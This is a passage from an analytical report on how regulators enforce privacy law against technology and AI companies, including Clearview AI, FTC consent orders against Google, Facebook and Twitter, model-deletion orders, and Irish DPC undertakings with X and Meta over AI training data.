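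Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it. It has no office in the EU, says it has no customers there, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The decision is hard to enforce in practice, because a European regulator cannot seize assets in New York and American courts traditionally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said that earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct and that it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. It put Clearview's database at more than 30 billion photographs, compared with the British regulator's figure of 20 billion in 2022.

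Clearview seriously contested its fine only in Britain, where the dispute was also about jurisdiction. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power over the company, because its customers were foreign police and security bodies whose work fell outside British data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal, so whether Clearview must pay was still undecided more than three years after the fine.

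Limits on jurisdiction therefore thwarted regulators in both cases, for opposite reasons. OpenAI opened an office in the EU, which removed it from the jurisdiction of the authority pursuing it. Clearview stayed out of the EU, so any authority could fine it but had no way to collect the money.

### The Illinois settlement

Clearview did accept limits in the United States. A 2008 Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires companies to get people's consent before taking their faceprints. It lets individuals sue for $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each deliberate or reckless one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups sued Clearview under this law in May 2020. The parties settled two years later, and Clearview admitted no wrongdoing.

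The settlement, which binds Clearview through an Illinois court, restricts who may use the database. It permanently bars Clearview from giving access to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States. For five years, Clearview also may not give access to any state or local body in Illinois, including the police. The company also had to stop offering free trials to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge, and to let Illinois residents block searches for their own faces.

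Clearview's withdrawal from private customers and from Illinois resulted more from litigation under the Illinois law as a whole than from the ACLU settlement alone. In early May 2020, about three weeks before the ACLU sued, Clearview told a federal court that it was cancelling the accounts of all private customers and of everyone in Illinois. It did so to fend off an injunction in another lawsuit under the same law. The ACLU's settlement then turned this voluntary step, which Clearview could have reversed at any time, into a duty that a court can enforce.

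There is little evidence that Clearview has complied. Anyone can check that the request form for Illinois residents exists, but it is much harder to check whether Clearview has kept private companies out of its database, because no outside monitor publishes reports on its customer list. The absence of a known breach is mildly reassuring, since the ACLU has the motive and legal standing to complain of one. The deal covers the database but not the matching software, and within weeks of the deal Clearview announced a version of the software that companies could use on their own photographs. The ban on serving Illinois public bodies expires in May 2027.

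This does not show that settlements work better than fines. Clearview's offices, its assets and nearly all of its customers are in the United States, so it could not ignore an Illinois court as it had ignored the Greek regulator. The plaintiff was also a private organisation using a law that lets individuals sue, not a regulator negotiating an undertaking. European regulators told Clearview to delete their residents' facial data, which would have removed part of its product. The ACLU obtained limits on sales to customers Clearview had already dropped, which were easier for the company to accept and left intact its main business with federal agencies and police outside Illinois.

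Money was a weak tool against Clearview even in the United States, its home country. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement in a separate class action that gave people whose faces were in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million on paper. Their lawyers took shares because Clearview did not have the cash to pay damages on that scale.

### How much of this applies to large developers

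Not all regulators struggle to collect fines. The Garante collected more than €37 million in 2025, according to its annual report. Much of its penalty work concerned aggressive telemarketing, especially in the energy sector. Regulators mostly have trouble collecting large contested fines and fines on companies abroad. PPC Land cites an estimate that European authorities have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and that courts have annulled or companies are still contesting about €2.8 billion of that total. The €2.8 billion overstates the failures, because courts will uphold some of the contested fines.

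In the same month as the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising, the biggest recent loss for a regulator. Its reasons were unrelated to jurisdiction. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly considered whether the company was at fault or whether the sum was proportionate. Amazon still owed nothing nearly five years after the regulator imposed the fine, though the regulator can reassess the case.

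Only 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. A second article by PPC Land (2026) on the Rome judgment gives an extreme example from Portugal, whose authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. Many of those cases were surely minor, but the chance of payment in the deterrence formula is low even before any appeal reduces it further.

Frontier AI developers resemble OpenAI more than Clearview. They want European customers and can pay, so a regulator that wins in court will probably collect its fine. In OpenAI's case, the Rome judge removed the risk of non-payment by requiring the €15 million guarantee. Delay is a harder problem to solve, as the Garante took 19 months from its emergency order to decide on the fine, and the court took another 16 to annul it. When the Garante issued the emergency order, ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI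 had replaced that model before the Garante decided on the fine, so even a fine that survived would have punished OpenAI for how it handled a product that no longer existed in that form.

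## Consent orders of the US Federal Trade Commission

Unlike European data protection authorities, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Section 5 of the FTC Act, the law it relies on most, bans unfair or deceptive business practices but carries no penalty for a first breach. The FTC therefore negotiates an order that sets out what the company must do, often for twenty years, and seeks a penalty if the company breaks it.

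### How an order creates a penalty

The FTC can, however, seek a civil penalty straight away if a company breaks one of the agency's specific rules, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, or a statute with its own penalties, such as the children's privacy law behind the Musical.ly case. Neither exception would normally apply to a chatbot developer that misleads adults about how it handles their data.

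Until 2021 the FTC could at least threaten to recover consumers' money. When it sought an injunction in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the court would often also order the company to repay customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that section 13(b) does not authorize such repayment orders. A lower court had ordered the payday lending business in that case to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still pursue refunds under section 19 of the Act, but it normally has to win an administrative case and then persuade a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

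This leaves the FTC with little leverage in its first negotiation with a company. Refusing to sign means legal costs, bad publicity and perhaps an injunction, but rarely a large payment. The lawyer Megan Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, notes that companies almost never pay anything in a first privacy case where consumers lost no money. On the bargaining theory, such a company will accept only terms that place little burden on it. Most of the burden of signing comes later, and the managers who sign may expect never to break the order, or to have left by the time anyone does.

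Once the order is final, each breach can cost a company up to $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. If the company keeps failing to comply, each day counts as a separate breach, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The maximum normally rises with inflation each year. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the inflation data, Rijo reports.

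The total penalty depends on how a court counts breaches. A single year-long failure carries a penalty of at most $19.4 million, which is trivial for a company with tens of billions in revenue. If the court counted every affected user, a breach involving 140 million people could in theory cost more than $7 trillion, which no court would award. Because the law sets only a maximum, Gray warns against assuming that the threat of massive penalties deters anyone. In practice, the two sides negotiate the amount, as they did the order.

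A case over a broken consent order is easier for the FTC to win than its original case against the company, because it has to show only that the company probably broke the order and does not have to prove that consumers were harmed. But the FTC gives up some control over the case. The Justice Department normally brings it, and the FTC can sue by itself only if the department declines or does nothing for 45 days.

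### Three companies that broke their orders

Google, Facebook and Twitter all signed orders within about eighteen months of each other, and all three later paid for breaking them.

| | Google | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order final | October 2011 | August 2012 | March 2011 |
| What led to it | Buzz, a social network, exposed Gmail users' contacts | Facebook made public some information that users had kept private | Hackers took over accounts in 2009 |
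| Later breach | Put tracking cookies on Apple's Safari browser | Gave outside apps data about users' friends | Used security phone numbers and email addresses for advertising |
| Who revealed the breach | A Stanford researcher and The Wall Street Journal | Journalists and a whistleblower | Twitter |
| Penalty | $22.5 million (2012) | $5 billion (2019) | $150 million (2022) |
| Penalty as a share of the previous year's revenue | 0.06% | 9% | 3% |

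Each order required the company to stop misleading users about how it protected their information, run a written programme to protect that information, and hire an outside professional to assess the programme every two years. Twitter's programme covered security, while Google's and Facebook's covered privacy more broadly. Google and Facebook also had to get users' consent before sharing their data in certain new ways.

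Google's breach came to light only four months after its order became final. Advertising networks use small files called cookies to follow people between websites. Safari blocked most of these cookies by default, and Google told Safari users that this setting did the same job as opting out of its tracking. But Google's code sent an invisible form through the browser, which made Safari accept the cookie as if the user had chosen to deal with Google. Jonathan Mayer, then a graduate student at Stanford, found the code. Google disabled it when The Wall Street Journal got in touch, before the FTC had acted. Publicity therefore ended the practice, and the order's main contribution was to let the FTC seek a penalty afterwards. Google paid the penalty without admitting liability.

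The penalty equaled about five hours of Google's revenue. If other companies drew any conclusion from it, they probably concluded that the penalty for breaking an order was low.

Facebook's order became final on 10 August 2012, the day after the FTC announced Google's penalty. The FTC later alleged in a complaint that, within about four months, Facebook had removed a notice from its privacy settings page that warned users that their friends' apps could collect their information. Facebook kept giving outside developers this kind of access for years. One developer's personality quiz collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data. The press exposed this in March 2018, and the FTC confirmed within days that it was investigating.

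That June, The New York Times reported that Facebook had also given device makers such as Apple and Samsung special access to profile information, in some cases for a decade. Facebook replied that its order made an exception for "service providers", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Facebook had helped write those terms, and whether its largest sharing arrangements breached the order could depend on what that phrase meant.

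The $5 billion penalty was by far the largest the FTC had ever obtained for a privacy violation. The settlement also required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and conduct a privacy review of each new product, and it required the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to personally certify compliance at regular intervals. These were real changes in governance, and outsiders could see some of them in the company's filings. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it placed few limits on the data Facebook could collect and use.

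In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order as well, and proposed to bar it from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta disputes that the FTC can rewrite the settlement on its own. Its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that only the judge's court has authority over the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. When both an agency and a court have approved an undertaking, it can be unclear which of them may tighten it.

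Twitter's first order dealt with security, after hackers guessed passwords to its administrative systems and sent messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. The order did not prevent a similar breach in July 2020, when a group led by a teenager took over dozens of prominent accounts, again including Obama's, to promote a bitcoin scam.

Twitter paid a penalty for a different breach. From May 2013 to September 2019, it took phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided to secure their accounts and matched them against advertisers' lists. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019, after ending it. The $150 million penalty and new order came in May 2022, so they cannot have caused the practice to end. The new order did, however, require Twitter to notify the affected American users, offer a secure way to log in without a phone number, and set up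 a privacy programme alongside its security programme. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) reproduces these requirements in an exhibit.

According to the petition, the misuse was an accidental result of "back-end engineering decisions", and Twitter never gave the data to advertisers. Both claims may be true. If the misuse was accidental, an order might fail to stop this kind of breach, because the threat of penalties does little to deter engineers who do not realise they are breaking a rule.

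### When staff cited the order

The best evidence that an FTC order can shape a company's conduct as it happens comes from Twitter in the months after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Musk invited journalists to examine internal records for a series of articles known as the Twitter Files. Employees worried that such broad access would expose users' private information and violate the order.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, later wrote that the agency's investigation had found that Musk gave staff instructions that would have put the company in breach of the order, according to MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says*. She wrote that the employees prevented a violation by disobeying him, as The Washington Times (2024) also reported. The journalists still saw internal documents, but staff did not give them unrestricted access to the systems.

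This account comes from the FTC, which had an interest in showing that its order worked. X Corp., as the company is now called, says it has never broken the 2022 order and calls the FTC's questions harassment. In December 2022, the FTC demanded that the company identify every journalist to whom it had given access to internal files, which X sees as an attack on free speech. The demand was broad, but the FTC could hardly avoid making some version of it, because it could not tell whether the company had exposed private data without asking who had seen what.

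If the FTC's account is right, the order worked because it gave employees a legal reason to refuse their new owner, which no fine for past conduct could have done. But the protection depended on employees knowing about the order and being willing to risk their jobs. The chief information security officer, chief privacy officer and chief compliance officer had all resigned on 9 and 10 November 2022, two weeks after the takeover. A company can lose most of the people who understand its undertakings long before the undertakings expire.

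The FTC watched the company far more closely after the takeover. In July 2023, X told a court that it had received 16 demand letters since Musk's purchase, compared with about 28 in the previous decade or more (Chapman 2023). X's 2026 petition refers in one place to more than 200 letters, but elsewhere it uses that figure for individual demands, several of which can appear in one letter. The count of 16 fits X's estimate of one letter every two weeks.

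X asked the court to end or loosen the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. The government replied that X did not claim the safeguards had become unnecessary or unworkable, only that "the FTC asked too many questions", according to Platformer's *The FTC takes aim at X*. The court refused in November 2023.

### Who checks compliance

No outside assessor is known to have exposed any of the three breaches, even though the orders required regular assessments for this purpose. Gray obtained the public versions of Google's and Facebook's assessments and tried to work out why they were so weak. The copies were redacted, so she may have missed some testing, but the parts she could read showed little of it.

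Google's assessor examined seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme, employees who worked on it, and a process for assessing risks. The evidence included a published privacy policy and a form for managers to complete when a privacy problem arose. The redacted 2012 report was 22 pages long, for a company with more than 30,000 employees and products from email to video. The report covered the period of the Safari breach, but the public version did not mention the breach. A later report excluded the phone maker Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it.

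Gray attributes this to the type of review. FTC officials had spoken of "audits", but the orders required only "assessments", and Google and Facebook chose a form called an attestation. In an attestation, the company's managers describe their own controls and choose the criteria, and the assessor reports whether the description is accurate. Gray cites a security expert who compares this to a high jumper designing the bar and choosing its height. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also distinguishes audits from assessments, as does the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle in work excerpted by the privacy news site PogoWasRight.

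Facebook's case shows that a clean report could mean little. Its first assessor concluded that its privacy programme met or exceeded the order's requirements, according to another IAPP article. The accounting firm PwC then approved Facebook's controls for the two years to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, but did not tell the public.

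The FTC could have rejected weak assessments, or used its power to request documents and carried out its own. In 2017 it charged Upromise, a college savings company, with breaking an order partly by submitting assessments that were too narrow. Gray also contrasts the FTC's approach with that of Ireland's data protection regulator, which reviewed Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and required 45 specific changes to its privacy practices. Facebook told the FTC that this review had given its privacy work "a substantial boost".

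In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC data security order as too vague to enforce. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders* describes how the agency responded with more specific requirements. Under the newer orders, assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions and may not rely mainly on what managers tell them, and the FTC must approve the choice of assessor.

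There is some evidence that this helped. When the FTC took action against Meta in 2023, it cited gaps and weaknesses that the assessor under the new order had found in the company's privacy programme. That is a better result than any known from the earlier assessments, although the FTC and Meta disagree about how serious the gaps were.

The evidence from Twitter is less clear. Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, alleged in 2022 that the company had never complied with its 2011 order. Twitter disputed this, but if he was right, a decade of assessments had failed to fix the problem. The accounting firm EY resigned as assessor in early 2023. David Roque, the EY partner on the project, later testified that he felt the FTC was "trying to influence the outcome" before the work had begun. An assessor who is paid by the company and needs the agency's approval can face pressure from both.

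X Corp says FTI Consulting, which replaced EY, found no material failure to comply between May 2023 and May 2025. The public version of the petition blacks out the details of the controls FTI tested, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were. X says it has spent nearly $17 million since 2022 on complying with the order, including answering the FTC's questions. That is roughly $4 million a year, a modest sum for two large programmes, but it would be wasted if the checks were unsound.

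### Orders to delete models

Some FTC orders require a company to delete models it trained on wrongly obtained data, in addition to setting rules for its future conduct. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement because the company has to give up what it built through the violation as well as the data. It interests AI regulators because it directly removes the company's gain, regardless of how likely a fine is.

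An early case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC said in 2021 that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, had misled many customers about whether the app's facial recognition feature was switched on, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts and any facial recognition models it had built with customers' photos, but imposed no penalty.

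The next year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, a weight loss app it offered to children as young as eight. It agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete data it had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission, and destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of its stores. The FTC said the system often misidentified innocent customers, especially women and people of colour, and staff followed or searched people as a result. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built from them, tell outside companies to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

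No public record shows that anyone independent verified the deletions. The orders relied on written confirmation from the companies, with penalties if it was false. This is better than an ordinary promise, but it still depends on the company's honesty. An inspector can check that a known file has been deleted from a known server, but it is much harder to prove that no copy survives elsewhere or that no later model was developed using the deleted one.

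The companies also had fairly little to lose. Everalbum had closed its app before the settlement, and Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. A frontier AI developer would have far more at stake, because its model might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and might generate most of its revenue, while the disputed data might be a tiny part of what it was trained on. The threat of deletion would therefore give the FTC much more leverage than a penalty of $53,088, but the developer would fight a deletion order much harder, and a court might well find the order disproportionate. The FTC has not yet sought the deletion of a frontier model.

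### How an order can disappear

The FTC can end an order early if it changes its mind. It ended its order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing service, within about a year of the company signing it.

Rytr offered a tool that wrote customer reviews. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged in September 2024 that some subscribers had used the tool to produce tens of thousands of reviews, and that its only likely use was to create fake ones. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service for writing reviews or testimonials. The FTC approved the order on 16 December 2024, a month before a new president took office, over the dissents of two Republican commissioners.

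One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman when the FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of such use. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The FTC concluded that Rytr had broken no law and that the original order burdened AI innovation without protecting anyone. The law firm blog Inside Privacy calls this the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

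The legal objections to the Rytr case were serious, and the dissenters had raised them from the start. Still, nothing about Rytr's product had changed. The FTC can reopen an order if facts or law have changed or if the public interest requires it, and it relied on the public interest, over which it claims broad discretion. Because Rytr had settled, no court had tested the accusations. Settling without a ruling is quick, but it also makes an order easier to undo than a judgment after a trial.

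The FTC has used the same power outside AI. It had let ExxonMobil buy an oil company on the condition that the company's former chief executive, Scott Sheffield, stay off Exxon's board. It later cancelled that condition for similar reasons, citing flaws in its own complaint.

X is now asking for the same treatment. In its May 2026 petition, X argues that the managers responsible for the breach have left, that other privacy laws already require most of what the order does, and that the paperwork takes engineers away from AI. It also cites a January 2026 ruling by a California appeal court that Twitter's privacy policy had told users about the advertising. That ruling undercuts the FTC's original accusation, but it came in a private lawsuit under state law, and the state's supreme court has agreed to review part of the case. Twitter also gave up its right to contest the order when it signed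 it.

The AI argument is the weakest. X itself says the order costs it a few million dollars a year. The order also doesn't cover information that users intend to make public, so X is largely free to train AI on public posts. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that X's sister company xAI still trains Grok on American users' posts by default.

The objection to the order's length has more support. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) sees no good reason for twenty-year orders by default. In *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, the lawyer John Villafranco (2026) adds that the FTC's orders from federal courts often have no end date, and that the agency has not seriously revisited this policy in decades. Twelve states led by Iowa back the petition, while privacy groups oppose it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026).

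The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the petition. Its technologist Bill Budington (2026) argues in *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a company should not escape its duties by changing its name. The Office of Senator Markey notes in a letter that the 2022 order had unanimous support and that two Republican commissioners called it an "excellent settlement". According to the FTC (2026), comments closed on 2 July 2026 and the commissioners were to vote afterwards. There is no public sign of a decision. X wants the order to end by 31 December 2026, before it has to prepare for another assessment.

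The president now has more influence over such decisions. In 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protection that had given FTC commissioners some independence from the White House, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. A twenty-year order will normally outlast several presidents, and any of them may now be able to choose commissioners who will drop it.

### The FTC and frontier developers in 2026

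The FTC has investigated frontier developers but is not known to have obtained an order against one over how it trains or tests its models. In July 2023 The Washington Post reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The agency asked about false statements ChatGPT made about real people and about the March 2023 data leak that also prompted the Italian investigation. No public complaint or settlement is known to have followed. The AI Action Plan called for the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, which makes a case against OpenAI on those grounds less likely.

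In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, with a focus on children and teenagers. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm, enforce age limits and make money from users' engagement. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It had used the same power in 2024 to examine large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that study ended in a staff report rather than a case.

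Some of the companies changed their products around this time, but the changes are hard to attribute to the FTC. OpenAI announced parental controls nine days before the inquiry began, and a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with the characters on its service, Character.AI. It mentioned questions from regulators, but families were also suing it.

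The FTC's proposed 2026 policy statement could discourage some safety measures. In it, the FTC warned that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC could then accuse a developer of deception for a change that a state required. How often this would happen depends on the statement's final wording and on whether courts accept the FTC's theory.

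The agency still pursues AI cases and long orders. In August 2026 it finalised twenty-year orders in a case against Cox Media Group, which had advertised an AI service that supposedly listened to people's conversations to target advertising. Rijo reports that the vote was 2–0. But the case concerned false marketing, and the law firm AGG's *FTC Enforcement Priorities* (2026) finds the agency concentrating on subscriptions, telemarketing and exaggerated promises of earnings, where specific rules let it seek penalties for a first offence.

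Frontier developers therefore face different risks from the same conduct. Google and Meta are still under long-running privacy orders, so a misleading claim about how their chatbots handle personal data could bring a penalty at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have no known FTC order of this kind. For the same claim, either would probably get a negotiated order first and would pay a penalty only if it broke that order.

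## Undertakings and supervised changes in Ireland and the United Kingdom

Ireland's DPC can fine a company for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, and the DPC has used that power heavily against social media companies. But when some of the same companies wanted to train AI models on their users' posts, the DPC asked them to wait and negotiated over safeguards. The UK's ICO did much the same. Neither regulator is known to have fined a frontier developer over how it trained a model.

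### X and twelve weeks of posts

X processed European users' public posts to train Grok from 7 May 2024, according to the DPC. X had given users some means of opting out in September 2023, but only began rolling out a dedicated control in July 2024. According to Pinsent Masons' *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI*, the DPC considered the safeguards inadequate when it reviewed a Grok model in May. It asked X to stop using the data or postpone the next version of Grok, and X refused to do either.

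On 8 August the DPC applied to the High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a power it had never used before. It sought far broader orders than it eventually obtained. According to the Irish Times, they would have covered X's use of personal data to train any AI system. X called the proposed orders "draconian" and said they would stop it from running essential parts of its platform in Europe.

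X also complained that it had received the court papers only two days before the hearing, and said it would need complex technical evidence to defend itself. It said a technical error had delayed the new opt-out, and that it had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. The DPC replied that the data processing was not complex, but accepted that X's safeguards since July were adequate.

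The judge, Leonie Reynolds, did not accept the technical error as an excuse. She thought a technology company should have given the controls to all its users from the start. She also considered the case urgent because Grok was still using the data X had gathered in the meantime.

The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) concession about the July safeguards probably explains why the undertaking was so narrow. *X faces Austrian complaint over AI data use*, in The Express Tribune, reported that X promised to stop using data it had collected before users could opt out. More precisely, according to the DPC, X agreed to suspend processing the personal data in public posts of users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) "which it processed between 7 May 2024 and 1 August 2024" to train Grok. On 4 September X replaced this temporary promise with a permanent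 one to delete the data and not process it, and the DPC agreed to end the case.

On that wording, the dates refer to when X processed a post. A post from 2015 would count if X had used it for training in June 2024. Some press accounts read as if the undertaking covered only posts written in those twelve weeks, a much smaller set. No public text of the undertaking shows which reading is correct.

On either reading, the undertaking left out posts that X began to process after 1 August. No reported term required X to delete or retrain a model already trained on the disputed posts, although the FTC had imposed such a requirement on Everalbum. On 13 August, five days after the first undertaking, xAI released Grok-2, presumably the version that the DPC had asked X to hold back.

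X's own figure implies that it gave up less than one post in 100,000. The bargaining theory predicts this kind of deal, because a company facing a possible ban on all its AI training in Europe would gladly delete a small dataset to avoid the ban. The DPC may have doubted that it could win a wider order after conceding that X's current safeguards were good enough.

The only public evidence that X deleted the data is its lawyer's statement in court that it had already done so. The DPC mentioned no inspection in its announcement that day. It may have checked privately, but neither side published an account of what X deleted or how. A statement to a judge is still stronger evidence than a press release, because of the risk of contempt.

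On 12 August, the privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, announced complaints against X in nine countries. It criticised the DPC for mainly challenging X's mitigation measures and lack of cooperation, rather than whether X could use the posts at all without asking for consent. To noyb, the court case appeared to concern only Article 36 of the GDPR, which requires companies to consult their regulator before starting certain high-risk uses of data. noyb also asked what would happen to data already in X's systems, and how X would separate European users' data from everyone else's.

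X's promise to delete data answered part of noyb's question about old data, but not the part about trained models. No public source explains how X separates European data. noyb took a stricter position on consent than European regulators later adopted. On the day the X case ended, the Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on the use of personal data in AI models. The board replied in December 2024 that a developer can sometimes rely on legitimate interest instead of consent, if it passes a case-by-case test. It added that training a model unlawfully can affect whether later use of the model is lawful.

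### Two inquiries into Grok

On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had complied with the GDPR when it used Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models. The inquiry covers whether the processing was lawful and transparent. IrishCentral reported that it concerns only the part of Grok's training data that X's Irish company controlled.

X's permanent undertaking did not settle whether X could train Grok on its users' posts at all. Seven months later, the DPC was still asking that question, which noyb had wanted it to ask in August 2024. The DPC has not publicly accused X of breaking the undertaking, but this may only mean that the undertaking was easy to keep.

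The DPC opened a second inquiry in February 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC launches probe into X’s Grok images* (2026) reports that it concerns the apparent creation and publication on X of sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. An undertaking about training data could hardly have prevented such images. X had already restricted Grok's image editing in January, after a public outcry and pressure from several governments, so the inquiry did not cause that change.

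There is no public sign of a decision in either inquiry. The training inquiry has lasted nearly 20 months, and xAI has released several new versions of Grok since it began. That inquiry could still lead the DPC to fine X and order it to change how it uses data. The undertaking ended the emergency court case, but it may have removed much of the pressure to answer the legal question quickly.

### Meta's year-long pause

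In May 2024 Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train its AI models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. On 14 June, after talks with the DPC, Meta paused the plan, and it did not begin training on European users' posts until 27 May 2025.

There is unusually good evidence that the DPC caused this delay. Meta announced that it was disappointed by the regulator's request, and a company that dislikes a decision has little reason to credit a regulator with it. Meta also said that the pause prevented it from launching its AI assistant in Europe for the time being, because the product would be second-rate without European data. But it launched the assistant there in March 2025, before the training began, so the pause perhaps harmed the company less than it had suggested.

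The DPC listed several improvements that Meta had made by May 2025. Meta gave users clearer notices, more warning, and an easier form for objecting. It also took steps to remove identifying details from the training data, added filters on what the models could produce, and revised its internal risk assessments. Meta kept the central feature of its plan, which was to use adults' public posts unless they objected.

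Britain offers a rough comparison, because Meta had paused there too at the ICO's request. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would resume in the UK after making it simpler to object and giving people longer to do so. The ICO said that it had not approved Meta's plan, and left the company to show that it was complying. The pause lasted about three months in the UK and nearly a year under the DPC. The DPC took longer partly because it had to coordinate with other European authorities and was waiting for the board's opinion. It is hard to say whether the longer wait gave Europeans better protection.

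A German consumer organisation sought a last-minute injunction to stop the European training, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025. After a provisional review, the court found that Meta could probably rely on legitimate interest. It reasoned that the posts were already public, that users could object or make their posts private, and that Meta had no milder option that would have been equally effective. It also noted that its view matched the DPC's.

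The safeguards the DPC negotiated therefore helped Meta in court. This is reasonable if the safeguards were good, but it gives a company another motive to cooperate, because accepting modest changes may protect it from a plaintiff who wants much larger ones.

The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. LinkedIn later accepted a similar duty. No public version of Meta's report is known, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filters removed much personal data or how many objections Meta honoured. They can check that an objection form exists, but not whether Meta left a particular person's posts out of a training run.

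### What the DPC's fines changed

The DPC's largest fines show what it achieved against the same companies when it used penalties, although these fines have little to do with AI. Each fine came with an order to change something.

| Company and date | Fine | What the order required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, owned by Meta (2021) | €225 million | Explain its use of data properly | Rewrote its European privacy policy; said its handling of data stayed the same |
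| Instagram, owned by Meta (2022) | €405 million | Protect children's data better | Had made teenagers' new accounts private by default in 2021, before the fine |
| Facebook and Instagram (January 2023) | €390 million | Find a valid legal basis for targeted advertising | Changed its legal basis in April 2023; in November, began asking users to consent or pay |
| Facebook (May 2023) | €1.2 billion | Suspend transfers of data to the US | A new EU–US arrangement let the transfers continue |
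| TikTok (2023) | €345 million | Fix its settings for children | Had made under-16s' accounts private by default in 2021, before the fine |
| LinkedIn (2024) | €310 million | Bring its targeted advertising within the law | Said it would comply; no specific product change is publicly tied to the order |
| TikTok (2025) | €530 million | Stop transfers to China if it could not make them lawful | A court stay let the transfers continue during TikTok's appeal |

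The DPC's January 2023 decision on advertising led to the clearest change. The DPC rejected Meta's argument that its contract with users entitled it to show them personalised advertising, and Meta switched its legal basis to legitimate interest. It did not move to consent until the EU's Court of Justice had cast doubt on that basis too and Norway's regulator had begun to charge it one million kroner (about €90,000) a day. In late October 2023 the European Data Protection Board extended Norway's temporary ban to the whole European Economic Area, and Meta announced its paid alternative within days.

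The €390 million fine therefore probably contributed less than the series of orders that followed it. The Norwegian penalty was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but it grew every day that Meta continued, and a wider ban was coming. This looks more like the enforcement pyramid than simple deterrence, although escalation took several authorities and a court ruling.

The children's cases are weaker evidence that fines work, because Instagram and TikTok had made some of the main changes before the DPC reached its decisions. The DPC opened its Instagram inquiry in 2020, so the inquiry may have encouraged Instagram's 2021 changes. TikTok changed its settings in January 2021, before the DPC opened its inquiry that September, so the company cannot have been reacting to a formal inquiry.

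By early 2026 the DPC had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, of the just over €4 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020. Italy's regulator collected more than that in 2025 alone. Most of the €20 million presumably came from a single €17 million fine on Meta in 2022.

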